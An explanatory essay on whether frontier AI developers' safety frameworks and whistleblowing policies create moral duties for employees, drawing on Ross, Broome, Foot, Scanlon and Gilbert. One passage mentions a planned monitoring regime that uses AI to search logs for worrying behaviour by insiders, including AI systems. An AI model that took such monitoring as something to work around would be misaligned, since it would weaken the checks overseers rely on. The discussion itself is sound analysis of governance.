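# Do an AI developer's internal safety rules bind its staff all things considered, or only within the project?

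## What are these safety rules, and what could it mean for them to bind someone?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A developer's safety rules are the rules it writes for itself about severe risks. They cover which tests a model has to go through before release, who may see the results, what safeguards the model needs, who approves the release, and who is told about problems. The rules are worded as obligations, with terms like "must", "shall" and "will not". Whether people have to follow the rules of the organisation they work for is a much older question than AI, and the answer depends partly on whom the rule addresses and partly on what "have to" means.

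### From the framework down to the sign-off

A developer's top-level safety rules are in a public document, the safety framework, which sets out how it will manage severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies started publishing frameworks in September 2023, sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. At about that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of these documents, listed six organisations that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

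Most of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might become able to do, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to protect it better against theft and misuse. For cases where the safeguards are not ready, nine of the frameworks include conditions for holding back a release and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for revising the framework.

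The working rules sit below the framework. Test procedures set when testing happens and which version of the model is tested. Several companies first remove the model's trained refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability. Sign-off rules determine who must approve a release, and information rules determine who sees what. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR examined, ordinary staff were to get summaries of the test reports with the most sensitive material removed, and a smaller group was to get something close to the full text.

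### Company, office-holder, employee

Most sentences in the frameworks have the company as their subject. Microsoft, for example, writes that "we" will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. California's Senate Bill 53, which gives some of these commitments the force of law, likewise requires the "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework.

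Other provisions apply to the holder of a named office. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy was well designed and properly carried out. The officer could also order a full round of tests at their own discretion. Rules commonly define offices in this way. John Rawls called any activity whose rules define offices, roles, moves and penalties a "practice", a definition that the philosopher Thomas Morawetz takes up. An office can also carry moral duties that nobody else has. *Morality and Role Obligations* (2023) gives the example of a commanding officer, who owes the soldiers under their command more care than a stranger would owe them. Whether a company can create that sort of duty by appointing someone is a separate question, but the possibility is one reason to consider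 the officer's position separately from everyone else's.

Rules about access to information apply to all other employees, as do the procedures for their own work. A framework itself may contain very little that addresses them directly. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised a process through which staff "may" anonymously tell the officer about possible breaches, which permits reporting but doesn't require it.

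These addressees are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain tests are complete. That promise leaves open which member of staff has to do what, and someone could accept that it binds the company but deny that it binds any particular engineer.

### An unfinished test

Take a developer whose framework requires a complete set of tests for help with biological weapons before any release. Three days before a launch one of the tests is unfinished. The partial results look harmless. The launch procedure requires an engineer's approval and forbids her to give it while a required test is incomplete, and her manager asks her to give it anyway. A colleague tells her that the rules bind her. The colleague could mean any of the following:

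- The rules require her to withhold approval.
- If she takes part in the project, she must withhold it.
- She has a duty to withhold it, though other considerations could outweigh that duty.
- She must withhold it, all things considered.

To say that the rules require something is to state a fact about the rulebook. Broome (2007), in *Requirements*, defines this use of "requires" formally. Suppose we have a source of requirements $S$ (such as the law or etiquette), a person $N$ and a possible situation $w$. The source has a code, which assigns a set of propositions, $R_S(N, w)$, to that person in that situation. $S$ requires $N$ to do something in $w$ if the proposition that $N$ does it belongs to the set. This leaves open whether $N$ has any reason to comply. For example, Broome points out that one can report that Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays without having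 any objection to eating meat on those days.

If the $N$ in the formula can stand for companies as well as people, then the company, the officer and the engineer each have their own set of requirements. The company's set can include "the company does not release before the tests are complete" while the engineer's set lacks "the engineer does not approve", even if her refusal is the only thing that would stop the launch. Broome makes a parallel point that morality need not require anyone to be alive, even though being alive may be a necessary condition of being moral. A source requires whatever is in its code, and the code need not contain every necessary condition of satisfying it. In the engineer's case, the launch procedure names her, so the requirement not to approve is in her set.

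Chess has requirements in this sense. Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, calls this formal normativity, the kind that any standard has if a person can meet it or fall short of it. His examples include chess, club rules, ancient honour codes, the law and the judging standards of the Miss America pageant. Someone can knowingly break such a standard without making any mistake. A father who lets his small daughter take back a move has broken a rule of chess, but nobody would say he should have held her to it. Howard and Laskowski (2023) contrast moving a pawn three spaces with driving drunk. There are reasons against both, in some sense of "reasons", but only driving drunk is a serious transgression.

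A rule about biological weapons tests differs from a rule about pawns because breaking it could get people killed. Broome's view can account for this. He thinks convention is probably not a source of reasons in its own right, but that morality sometimes supports it, since a breach can cause upset and embarrassment. Morality can support a safety rule in the same way. But then the engineer's reason to follow the rule comes from the danger, and is only as strong as the danger in the particular case. If she is to have a reason to follow the rule even where she can see no danger, it has to come from something else, perhaps her having agreed to follow it.

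### "Relative to the project"

The claim that she must withhold approval if she takes part is different from a report of what is in the rulebook. Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) has an example of each. The secretary of a club tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member answers that he is resigning tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of him. The secretary does not need to take anything back, because the "should" rests on the rule alone. In the other example, a nurse says that she has to make her rounds at a certain time. Her "has to" rests on her unquestioning acceptance of a role, and she can withdraw that acceptance.

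The claim that safety rules bind only "relative to the project" could mean two things. It could mean that the rules are part of the project's code, as the smoking-room rule is part of the club's. They would then apply to an engineer for as long as she is on the staff, even if she has handed in her notice and lost all interest in the company. Or it could mean that the rules bind her only because she accepts the project and her part in it, and stop binding her once she no longer does, even if she still works there. Neither kind of requirement is yet a duty that should matter to someone who asks why she ought to care about the project at all.

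Joining does not obviously change that. Broome (2005) argues in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that adopting an end, such as a project's, cannot create a reason to pursue it where there was none, because the end may be pointless, stupid or harmful. Joseph Raz, with whom he is arguing in that paper, agrees with him on this point. But people usually join a company by signing something, and signing might create a reason where merely adopting an end cannot, most obviously if it counts as a promise. The classic treatment of duties that can be outweighed also deals with promises.

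### Duties that can lose

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way he finds that he could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, by breaking the appointment. He thinks he would be justified in breaking it, and so does nearly everyone. The puzzle is how to describe this. Kant, as Ross reports him, held that the duty to keep a promise allows no exception for relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, and that promises matter so far as keeping them does that.

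Ross rejects both. If he could do equal good by keeping his promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise, but on Moore's view he would have no reason to prefer it. So the promise has some weight of its own, though not unlimited weight, since he would then have to keep it even if that meant walking past the accident.

He solves this by separating a prima facie duty from a duty proper. An act is a prima facie duty if it belongs to a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, repairing a wrong or helping someone in distress, that would make it a duty proper if it belonged to no other such kind. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all the kinds it belongs to. Breaking the appointment tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, but it also tends to be right because it relieves distress, which matters more in this case.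 The promise still has moral force, which is why a person who rightly breaks one will usually still apologise.

Ross disliked the label "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, while he meant an objective feature of the situation. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto duty" instead, meaning a real duty that counts in every case it covers but can be outweighed.

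At least two such duties might apply to the engineer. She may have agreed to follow the rules when she took the job, and if that amounts to a promise, a slightly earlier launch does not outweigh it. She also has a duty not to injure people, which Ross thought more stringent than the duty to do them good, and approving an untested model may put them at risk. Ross thought that such principles are self-evident but that verdicts about particular acts never are. When duties conflict, a person studies the situation and forms a considered opinion about which is more pressing, and she takes a moral risk in acting on it. The engineer could therefore be quite sure that she has a duty to withhold approval but not know whether it outweighs her other duties.

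### When the rule holds and the verdict goes the other way

What someone must do, "all things considered", is what she must do after everything relevant is taken into account. Broome uses the word "ought" only for this conclusion. He describes two steps from a requirement to the conclusion. First, the requirement has to give the person a reason. Second, if there are conflicting requirements, the conflict has to be settled, either because one source of requirements dominates all the others or because the reasons on one side weigh more. The argument from "the rules require it" to "she must do it" can fail at either step.

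The father at the chessboard is an example of the first failure. The engineer's case becomes an example of the second if we change the facts a little. Suppose criminals are using a flaw in the current model to shut down hospital computers, and the new version closes the flaw. Nobody with the power to waive the rule can be reached in time, switching off the current model would do the hospitals as much harm, and an almost identical model passed the unfinished test last month. The procedure still forbids her to approve the new version. She may well still have a duty to respect the procedure, but it is hard to believe that she must, all things considered, let the attacks continue until the test is done. The case is contrived, and real engineers seldom know this much, but one coherent case is enough to show that the rule can require something of her that she has no all-things-considered duty to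 do.

The rules may also permit her to do something she plainly should not, such as approving after she notices a serious danger that no test covers. Likewise, showing that a safety rule creates no duty of its own would not give anyone permission to break it, because the danger that the test was meant to detect would still be a reason to wait.

Some philosophers doubt that this last "must" has any special standing. Foot argued that moral judgments have no better claim than rules of etiquette to give everyone reasons automatically, whatever they care about. Baker, who has doubts of his own, observes that philosophers tend to explain the contrast with merely formal rules by metaphor or emphasis, as when they say that moral requirements *really* tell a person what to do. If Foot is right, morality has no more automatic authority than a club's rules, but this gives the company's launch procedure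 no additional authority. She also thought that people who care about the good of others have reasons to act because of that concern, and an engineer who does not want to help cause an epidemic has a reason to care about the test result.

Few defenders of such duties claim that they outweigh every conflicting reason. Ross wrote in 1930 that almost all moralists except Kant accept that it is sometimes right to break a promise, and it would be strange to treat a launch procedure as stricter than a promise. Political philosophers can take a similar view of the duty to obey the law. Fives says in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* that conflicting reasons can defeat even obligations people take on voluntarily, and gives the example of people duty bound to an unjust regime. The serious disagreement is over whether the engineer has any duty to follow the rule beyond her duty not to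 endanger people, and how much it would take to outweigh that further duty.

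## What do the written rules ask of employees?

The engineer with the unfinished test has a launch procedure that names her. Companies rarely publish procedures that detailed, so outsiders have to work out what an AI developer requires of its staff from its safety frameworks and its policies on reporting breaches. These documents consist mostly of promises by the company, but they also assign duties to a few office-holders and, at Anthropic, at least one duty to all staff.

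### What would count as a breach?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it as the company's policy in mid-November. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework.

The commitments differ in strength. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to promise that it will follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards, which the company describes as public goals that it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments". The first version of the policy was stricter in one respect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its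 models reached the next level of capability.

Suppose that Anthropic's latest Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models, describes a check on how staff use an unreleased model, and a manager switches the check off for a month to save time. An engineer who notices probably hasn't caught a violation, or not yet. Anthropic has promised either to keep its practice in line with the report or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this does not cover temporary changes. So the month without the check could comply with the policy, provided the company discloses it later.

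Other commitments are stricter. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust is an independent body that can elect some of the company's directors. An employee who learned that the executives had skipped this step would have a clear case that they had broken the rules. It would be harder for her to show that they had broken the promise to delay development, if necessary, when Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Few engineers would know what evidence the executives had.

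A company may admit to breaking its rules even though no particular employee broke them. In October 2024, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it did not attribute them to any member of staff.

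### The officer's duties

Anthropic's policy lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer: proposing updates to the policy, approving relevant decisions about development and deployment, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, overseeing its implementation, dealing with reports of noncompliance, and making judgment calls about how to interpret and apply it. Jared Kaplan held the post in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report, deciding together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

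These duties come with the office, and the same document gives the engineer no similar ones. But they mostly require the officer to make decisions, with little guidance on what to decide. The list does not oblige the officer to block a release that fails some stated test. The officer can also interpret the policy, so something that looks like a breach to an engineer may not be one after the officer has ruled on it.

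An officer who approves decisions, interprets the rules and receives complaints is in an awkward position when a complaint is about one of those decisions. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff choose who receives a report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

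### May report, must report

Version 3.4, like version 2.2, lets other employees report potential noncompliance anonymously but does not require them to report it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any noncompliance it finds and protect the reporting employee from retaliation. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its practices, Anthropic describes two other channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

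An employee who reports nothing might still violate Anthropic's Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which lists reporting suspected noncompliance among employees' responsibilities. The company released the current version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic says this version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which should help someone who is unsure whether she has seen one. The policy allows exceptions through a form and lists dismissal as a sanction.

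This duty to report would be hard to enforce against someone who keeps quiet. Since staff may report anonymously, the company cannot easily tell who has reported, and an employee accused of silence might have to give up her anonymity to clear herself. The threat of dismissal seems better suited to a manager who punishes someone for reporting.

A duty to report also does little unless employees can see enough to become suspicious. Anthropic previously promised the full text of each Risk Report to everyone with ordinary clearance. Since July, it has required that at least 200 employees receive the full text and that all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. It attributes the change to the company's growth and to information that is both highly sensitive and material to the risk assessment. An employee outside the smaller group may therefore lack the information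 that would show her something is wrong.

Surveillance could also make it harder to report noncompliance. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. At that threshold, the company plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold when it filed. The company has good reasons to watch for theft and sabotage, but an engineer collecting documents for a noncompliance report could look much like a thief to an automated monitor. The promise against retaliation would still apply to her,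 though she might find it hard to stay anonymous.

### Refusing to take part

The noncompliance policy also protects an employee who refuses to do something she reasonably believes would violate the Responsible Scaling Policy. This provision comes closest to the engineer's situation three days before the launch.

If she worked at Anthropic, the provision would let her refuse her manager's request as long as she reasonably believed that approval would violate the policy. She would not lose that protection just because the officer later read the policy differently. It is less clear what happens if the officer has already ruled that the release complies and she still disagrees. She could argue that the officer plainly misread the policy, but the "reasonably believes" standard is harder to meet once the person responsible for interpreting the policy has given her an answer.

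The launch procedure, not the protection, requires her to refuse. The protection applies only if her belief is about the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it cannot specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A launch procedure could therefore require a particular test that the policy does not. An engineer who refused to approve a release without that test would be following the procedure, but this clause would not protect her if she had no reason to think that skipping the test also violated the policy. It also would not cover someone who thought a release was dangerous but could not connect the danger to anything the company had promised. She might have other protection, from the law or from another internal policy.

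In the December 2025 version, Anthropic treated internal reports of noncompliance as "protected activity", which suggests that the law already forbids retaliation against the people who make them. AIWI pointed out that such a statement could have various legal bases and wanted to know which one the company meant. If the protection comes only from company policy, its value to a dismissed engineer depends on whether she can enforce that policy.

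AIWI also gives figures on retaliation, though they come from the US securities regulator and not from AI companies. In 75 per cent of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first raised the matter internally. Of the retaliation cases that the regulator documented, 95 per cent involved people who had done so. That may be because most whistleblowers go to their employer first, so the second figure doesn't show that going straight to the regulator is safer. But the figures do show that some people who report internally suffer retaliation, and a written promise against it is worth having.

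### A gap in the permission to report outside

Suppose the engineer reports a breach, nobody acts, and she wants to take it to a regulator. The noncompliance policy's clause on outside reporting covers potential violations of law, and a breach of a voluntary policy may not be one.

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework and its voluntary safety policy in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary safety policy, and the company says that it may go beyond the law or differ from it. How far the law also applies to the voluntary policy is a legal question, but an employee who read both documents would reasonably conclude that violating the compliance framework is a legal matter and that violating the Responsible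 Scaling Policy may not be.

If the executives relied heavily on the danger from other companies' models and never asked the Trust to approve the Risk Report, they plainly broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who suspects this has a responsibility to tell the company. But unless the omission also broke the compliance framework or some other legal requirement, the clause on outside reporting does not cover telling a regulator, and the policy does not clearly permit her to tell anyone else outside the company.

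This may not matter in many of the worst cases. Both frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, so a serious failure to guard against either threat could well breach both. The clause also covers *potential* violations, and an employee would not need to prove that the company had broken the law. The gap is probably wider for Anthropic's promises about how it governs itself, such as who approves what, and for promises that depend on what its competitors do.

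Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations (contractual bans on criticising the company) in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. If it does offer an agreement with such a clause, the clause cannot stop them from disclosing that it exists. This promise protects criticism but does not release anyone from confidentiality. An engineer could say publicly that she thinks the company is failing to follow its policy, but the promise does not permit her to publish the unredacted Risk Report to prove it.

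Anthropic takes some safety measures that are not yet in a policy whose breach staff could report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The company is also considering updating its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. An employee could object if the company quietly dropped a step it had never written into the policy, but she would struggle to call that noncompliance.

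### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework divides responsibilities in a similar way to Anthropic's. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Any employee may raise concerns about a potential violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy but, as under Anthropic's framework, is not required to.

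OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after what AIWI calls the company's scandals of that year, and was the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind. Anthropic's reporting policy differs in that it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic's rules on reporting other misconduct were in unpublished documents.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals less with individual staff. Under its 2025 versions, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body judges the case for its safety adequate. This rule gives the body's members a duty but not the engineers who supply the evidence. AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published at most fragments of their whistleblowing policies. Employees at these companies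 may have reporting duties as strict as those at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check.

The table sets out the provisions that bear on individuals.

| Document | Addressee | What staff must do | What staff may do | Exceptions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The company; the Responsible Scaling Officer; the chief executive | The officer carries out six listed duties; the officer and chief executive decide on Risk Reports | Report potential noncompliance, by name or anonymously; raise safety concerns publicly despite a non-disparagement clause | The company may depart from safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes | "Corrective action", with no penalty specified |
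| Anthropic, Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy (February 2026) | Employees | Report suspected noncompliance | Refuse to do what they reasonably believe violates the Responsible Scaling Policy; ask informally about possible violations; report potential violations of law outside the company | By form | Dismissal |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), with the Raising Concerns Policy (October 2024) | The company; the Safety Advisory Group; its leaders | The group reviews and recommends; the leaders decide | Raise concerns about potential violations | The company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Corrective action, with no penalty specified in the framework |
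| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025 versions) | The company; its governance bodies | The responsible body reviews the safety case before general release | No permission specific to staff | None specific to staff | None specific to staff |

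## Does a company rule create a moral duty for the employee?

If the engineer with the unfinished test has a further duty to follow the launch procedure, beyond her duty not to endanger people, it could come from a promise she made, from her job, or from doing something together with her colleagues.

### Her word

New employees usually sign an agreement to follow company policy. That promise can be morally binding even if no court would enforce it, as many everyday promises are. If the engineer promised to follow the launch procedure, she has a reason to withhold approval that doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

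T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by the assurance the promise gives. If someone deliberately leads another person to count on her, knowing that he wants that assurance, she must do what she said unless he releases her or she has a special justification. The engineer's employer can't supervise every test, so it has an interest in knowing that nobody will approve a release early. If she agreed to follow the procedure, she gave her employer that assurance, and she can't withdraw it just because some results look harmless.

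But she may not have promised to follow the launch procedure. On her first day she probably clicked through a stack of policies, and the procedure may not have existed yet. A general agreement to follow whatever the company may write gives only weak assurance about any particular rule. She may also have agreed to follow her manager's instructions, which now conflict with the procedure. That is a smaller problem, because such an agreement presumably doesn't cover orders to break the employer's own procedures. The argument for a duty is much stronger if the employee read the launch procedure, took on the job of approving releases and knew that other people would stop checking once she had signed. An ordinary employee may have promised very little about an obscure rule.

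She also made the promise to the company, so the company can release her from it, though the manager in the example cannot. She promised nothing to the people an epidemic would kill. If she approves the model and it harms them, they can complain that she endangered them, but not that she broke a promise to them. The company's published framework may be a promise to the public, but she did not make it.

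If the procedure required her to delete unfavourable results, it seems better to say that her promise to follow it wouldn't bind her at all than to say that it would bind her a little and be easily outweighed by other duties. Ross noticed that a person who rightly breaks a promise will usually still apologise, but nobody would expect her to apologise to the company for keeping the evidence. Scanlon's emphasis on assurance helps to explain why, since an employer has no legitimate interest in being able to count on its staff to hide dangers. The case of the hospitals under attack is different because the launch rule is a good rule that happens to do harm this time. If she breaks it to get the flaw closed, she probably does owe her colleagues an explanation.

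Some employees sign because they have little choice. Margaret Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, reports that philosophers usually deny that coerced agreements are binding. The political philosopher A. John Simmons, whom she discusses, extends this to some agreements that are not coerced. His example is a person who must either accept burdensome duties of citizenship, such as military service, or emigrate. His reason is that the citizen's agreement is unconscionable. It would be odd to say that about an engineer's undertaking not to approve untested models, even if her position seems similar because her visa depends on her job.

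### Her job

Michael Hardimon argued in "Role Obligations" (1994) that signing up for a job does not fully explain the duties that come with it. He defined a role obligation, in a passage Simmons quotes, as a moral requirement that comes with a person's role in an institution. The role's purpose determines what the person must do, and the role itself gives the requirement its force. The role may be political (citizen), familial (sister) or occupational (bus driver).

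The engineer's role as approver exists to keep models from being released before anyone has found out what they can do. If Hardimon is right, she has a moral duty to withhold approval because she holds that job, whatever terms she clicked through on her first day. The role's purpose also makes her obligations different from the handbook's rules. If she notices a serious danger that no test covers, her role arguably requires her to raise it, even though no rule does. And if the handbook requires her to save a copy of every test report in a folder that nobody opens, it's doubtful that her role requires this too, since an unread copy doesn't serve that purpose.

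Hardimon attacked what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, and that the obligations of roles nobody signs on for, such as being a sister, are extremely problematic if they exist at all. He thought this view distorted morality in general and left out something vital even about jobs. His complaint has some merit. A nurse who goes back to check on a patient after her shift is not thinking about her contract, and most people would think less of her if she were. Simmons defended the standard view in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), arguing that a version of it is standard because it is true.

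The engineer signed on, so both philosophers can say she has a duty. Their views differ on someone who never accepted the role. Suppose the usual approver falls ill and the manager types a junior engineer's name into the launch form without asking him. If the duty comes from the role alone, he may have it as soon as his name is on the form. If it comes from signing on, he has no duty as approver, although he still must not lie on the form or put people in danger. Simmons seems to be right about this case, at least at first. But if the junior engineer sees his name, says nothing and lets everyone believe somebody is checking the tests, he has probably accepted the job by his conduct.

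Simmons applies the same standard to the state. According to Fives, he holds that there is no duty to obey the law as things stand, because most citizens never voluntarily took one on. It is more plausible that employees took on a duty to follow company rules, because they applied for their jobs and can usually leave. So a person could consistently reject a general duty to obey the law but accept that the engineer has a duty to follow a launch procedure.

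The role itself is a doubtful source of moral force because a company can write any job description it likes. A developer could create the post of release accelerator, whose function is to get approvals signed before the tests are finished. Surely the person who took that post wouldn't acquire a moral duty to hurry people into signing. Roles inside unjust institutions raise the same problem on a larger scale. A defender of role obligations can plausibly reply that only worthwhile roles create them. But then the engineer's duty rests partly on the good that careful testing does, and the role explains less than it seemed to. It still explains why the duty falls on her in particular and not on everyone in the building who could have checked the tests.

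### Her colleagues

Gilbert starts from much smaller arrangements. Mike proposes to Jane that he walk Fido at three and she feed him at five, and Jane agrees. Gilbert thinks the standard account, which treats this as an exchange of promises, connects the two obligations too loosely. If Mike promised first, he would be bound before Jane was. If he then failed to walk the dog, Jane's promise would still stand, because only Jane can break it. But in an ordinary agreement, both people become bound at the same time, and once either breaks the agreement, neither has any further obligation under it.

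On Gilbert's account, Mike and Jane make a joint decision when each openly expresses readiness to accept, together with the other, that he is to walk Fido and she is to feed the dog. They then have what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. A worker who has decided to eat in the factory cafeteria has a reason to go there, but she can remove that reason by changing her mind. A party to a joint commitment can't do the same, because ending the commitment takes the agreement of everyone in it. This is why Gilbert speaks of an obligation and not just a reason. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) explains in the same way why people engaged in a shared activity have obligations to one another and need the others' agreement to leave early.

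Suppose the engineer, her manager and the rest of the launch team have jointly accepted that nobody approves a release until the tests are complete. She then owes it to the others to withhold approval until that point. Gilbert holds that the parties to an agreement must also not interfere with one another's compliance, so the manager violates an obligation to her just by pressing her to approve the release early. An account based on the engineer's own promise has trouble explaining his obligation, since he may have promised her nothing.

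These obligations do not depend on whether the plan is any good. Gilbert thinks two friends create obligations when they agree that, when one leaves the room, she will say "Bip" and the other will say "Bop". She thinks the same of Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. But in her view, an obligation does not by itself settle what a person should do. A person may break an agreement to attend a party in order to save a life, and may even be obliged to break it.

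Gilbert contrasts this with another kind of obligation. Sally is out walking when a child falls and breaks an arm, and she has an obligation to help immediately. A minute later, an elderly person nearby has a heart attack. Gilbert thinks Sally's obligation to help the child immediately has disappeared, so she violates nothing by running to the elderly person. (Ross would presumably say that the duty to the child remains but is outweighed.) An obligation created by an agreement doesn't disappear this way. If the engineer approves the new version to stop the attacks on the hospitals, she does the right thing but violates an obligation to her colleagues, which remains in force until they release her.

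In the 1993 article, Gilbert tries to stay neutral on whether this obligation is a moral one, but she mentions that she has elsewhere suggested it is not, and she still finds that a useful way to see it. She thinks the obligation still matters morally, just as the non-moral fact that a certain cheese will blind your guests affects what you morally ought to serve. A review of her 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the same distinction between a genuine obligation and a moral requirement.

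Of these theories, Gilbert's comes closest to a duty that exists only within the project. The engineer owes the duty to the other participants, only they can release her from it, and it ends when the commitment ends. She would still owe them a refusal even if she lost all interest in the project. By contrast, the smoking-room rule in Foot's club may give a resigning member no reason to do anything, and the requirement that Foot's nurse make her rounds lapses once the nurse stops accepting her role.

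It is less clear that a company's staff have a joint commitment of this sort. Everyone involved must openly express to the others a readiness to commit. They needn't know each other well, since Gilbert allows that two people who have only exchanged emails can make an agreement. But an employee who silently accepts a policy posted on an internal page has not obviously expressed anything to anyone. A launch team that goes through the checklist together every morning is much more likely to have a joint commitment than a company of several thousand.

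Gilbert argues against the promise account by pointing out that once one party breaks a joint commitment, it no longer requires anything of the others. This also causes difficulty for a safety rule. Suppose an engineer finds out that an executive has already skipped a required step. The engineer's obligation to the team may have lapsed just when someone needs to insist on the step. She would still have the duty not to endanger people, but she had that duty before anyone wrote the procedure.

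Broome's doubt about ends also applies here. He denied that adopting a pointless or harmful end creates a reason to pursue it, while Gilbert thinks that even a personal decision gives a reason, because acting consistently with it is good in some way. Suppose two people plan a robbery, but the driver thinks better of it and leaves, and his partner feels let down. Gilbert can explain why the partner has a complaint that a passer-by would not have. It is harder to believe that the driver had any reason to stay. Someone could accept that joint commitments make people answerable to each other but deny that this always gives them a reason to act. On that view, the engineer's colleagues would be entitled to an explanation even if a foolish rule gave her no reason to comply.

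### Foot and the silly rules

A rulebook can't create duties on its own. Foot shows why in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, with a dilemma for philosophers who think that every moral "should" gives everyone a reason. Either people can create reasons by making up any silly rules and adding the word "should", or a "should" can apply to someone without giving that person a reason. If the second is true, those philosophers must explain why a moral "should" always gives one.

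It would be absurd if a company could create moral duties just by issuing a memo. Those who base the employee's duty on promises, roles or joint commitments can agree, because each of these adds something to the memo. But Foot's argument also applies to what they add. When she made it, she thought that moral considerations, presumably including those about keeping one's word, give reasons only to people with suitable desires or interests. On this view, an engineer who cared about nobody and had nothing to lose would have no reason to keep her promise to the company, although we could still call her dishonest.

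Foot thought that this left most of morality intact. She describes a group of people who share an aim, such as preventing a war or protecting the environment, and who tell each other that certain things should be done. They don't need to keep adding "because we want to prevent a war". They also don't say that a shopkeeper outside the group should move his shop because it is in their way. People on a safety team often talk like this. Colleagues who all want to avoid helping someone make a weapon can say "We should finish the test" without defending it, but this may not motivate a colleague who joined for the salary.

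Rules that rest on shared concern need not be fragile, if Foot is right. Kant objected to treating people as volunteers in the army of duty, and Foot replied that volunteers can be steadfast. As far as she knew, the people of Leningrad did not worry during the siege that their loyalty to the city depended on their caring about it. She also denied that a person who acts on her concerns must recalculate on each occasion. Someone who cares about living openly and in good faith with her neighbours can reject dishonesty even when she could hide it and undo its bad effects. An engineer with that concern has a reason to follow the launch procedure even when the results look harmless, because she wants to be a colleague whose approval others can rely on. A developer can't count on every employee to feel this way, so it has good reason to have sanctions as well.

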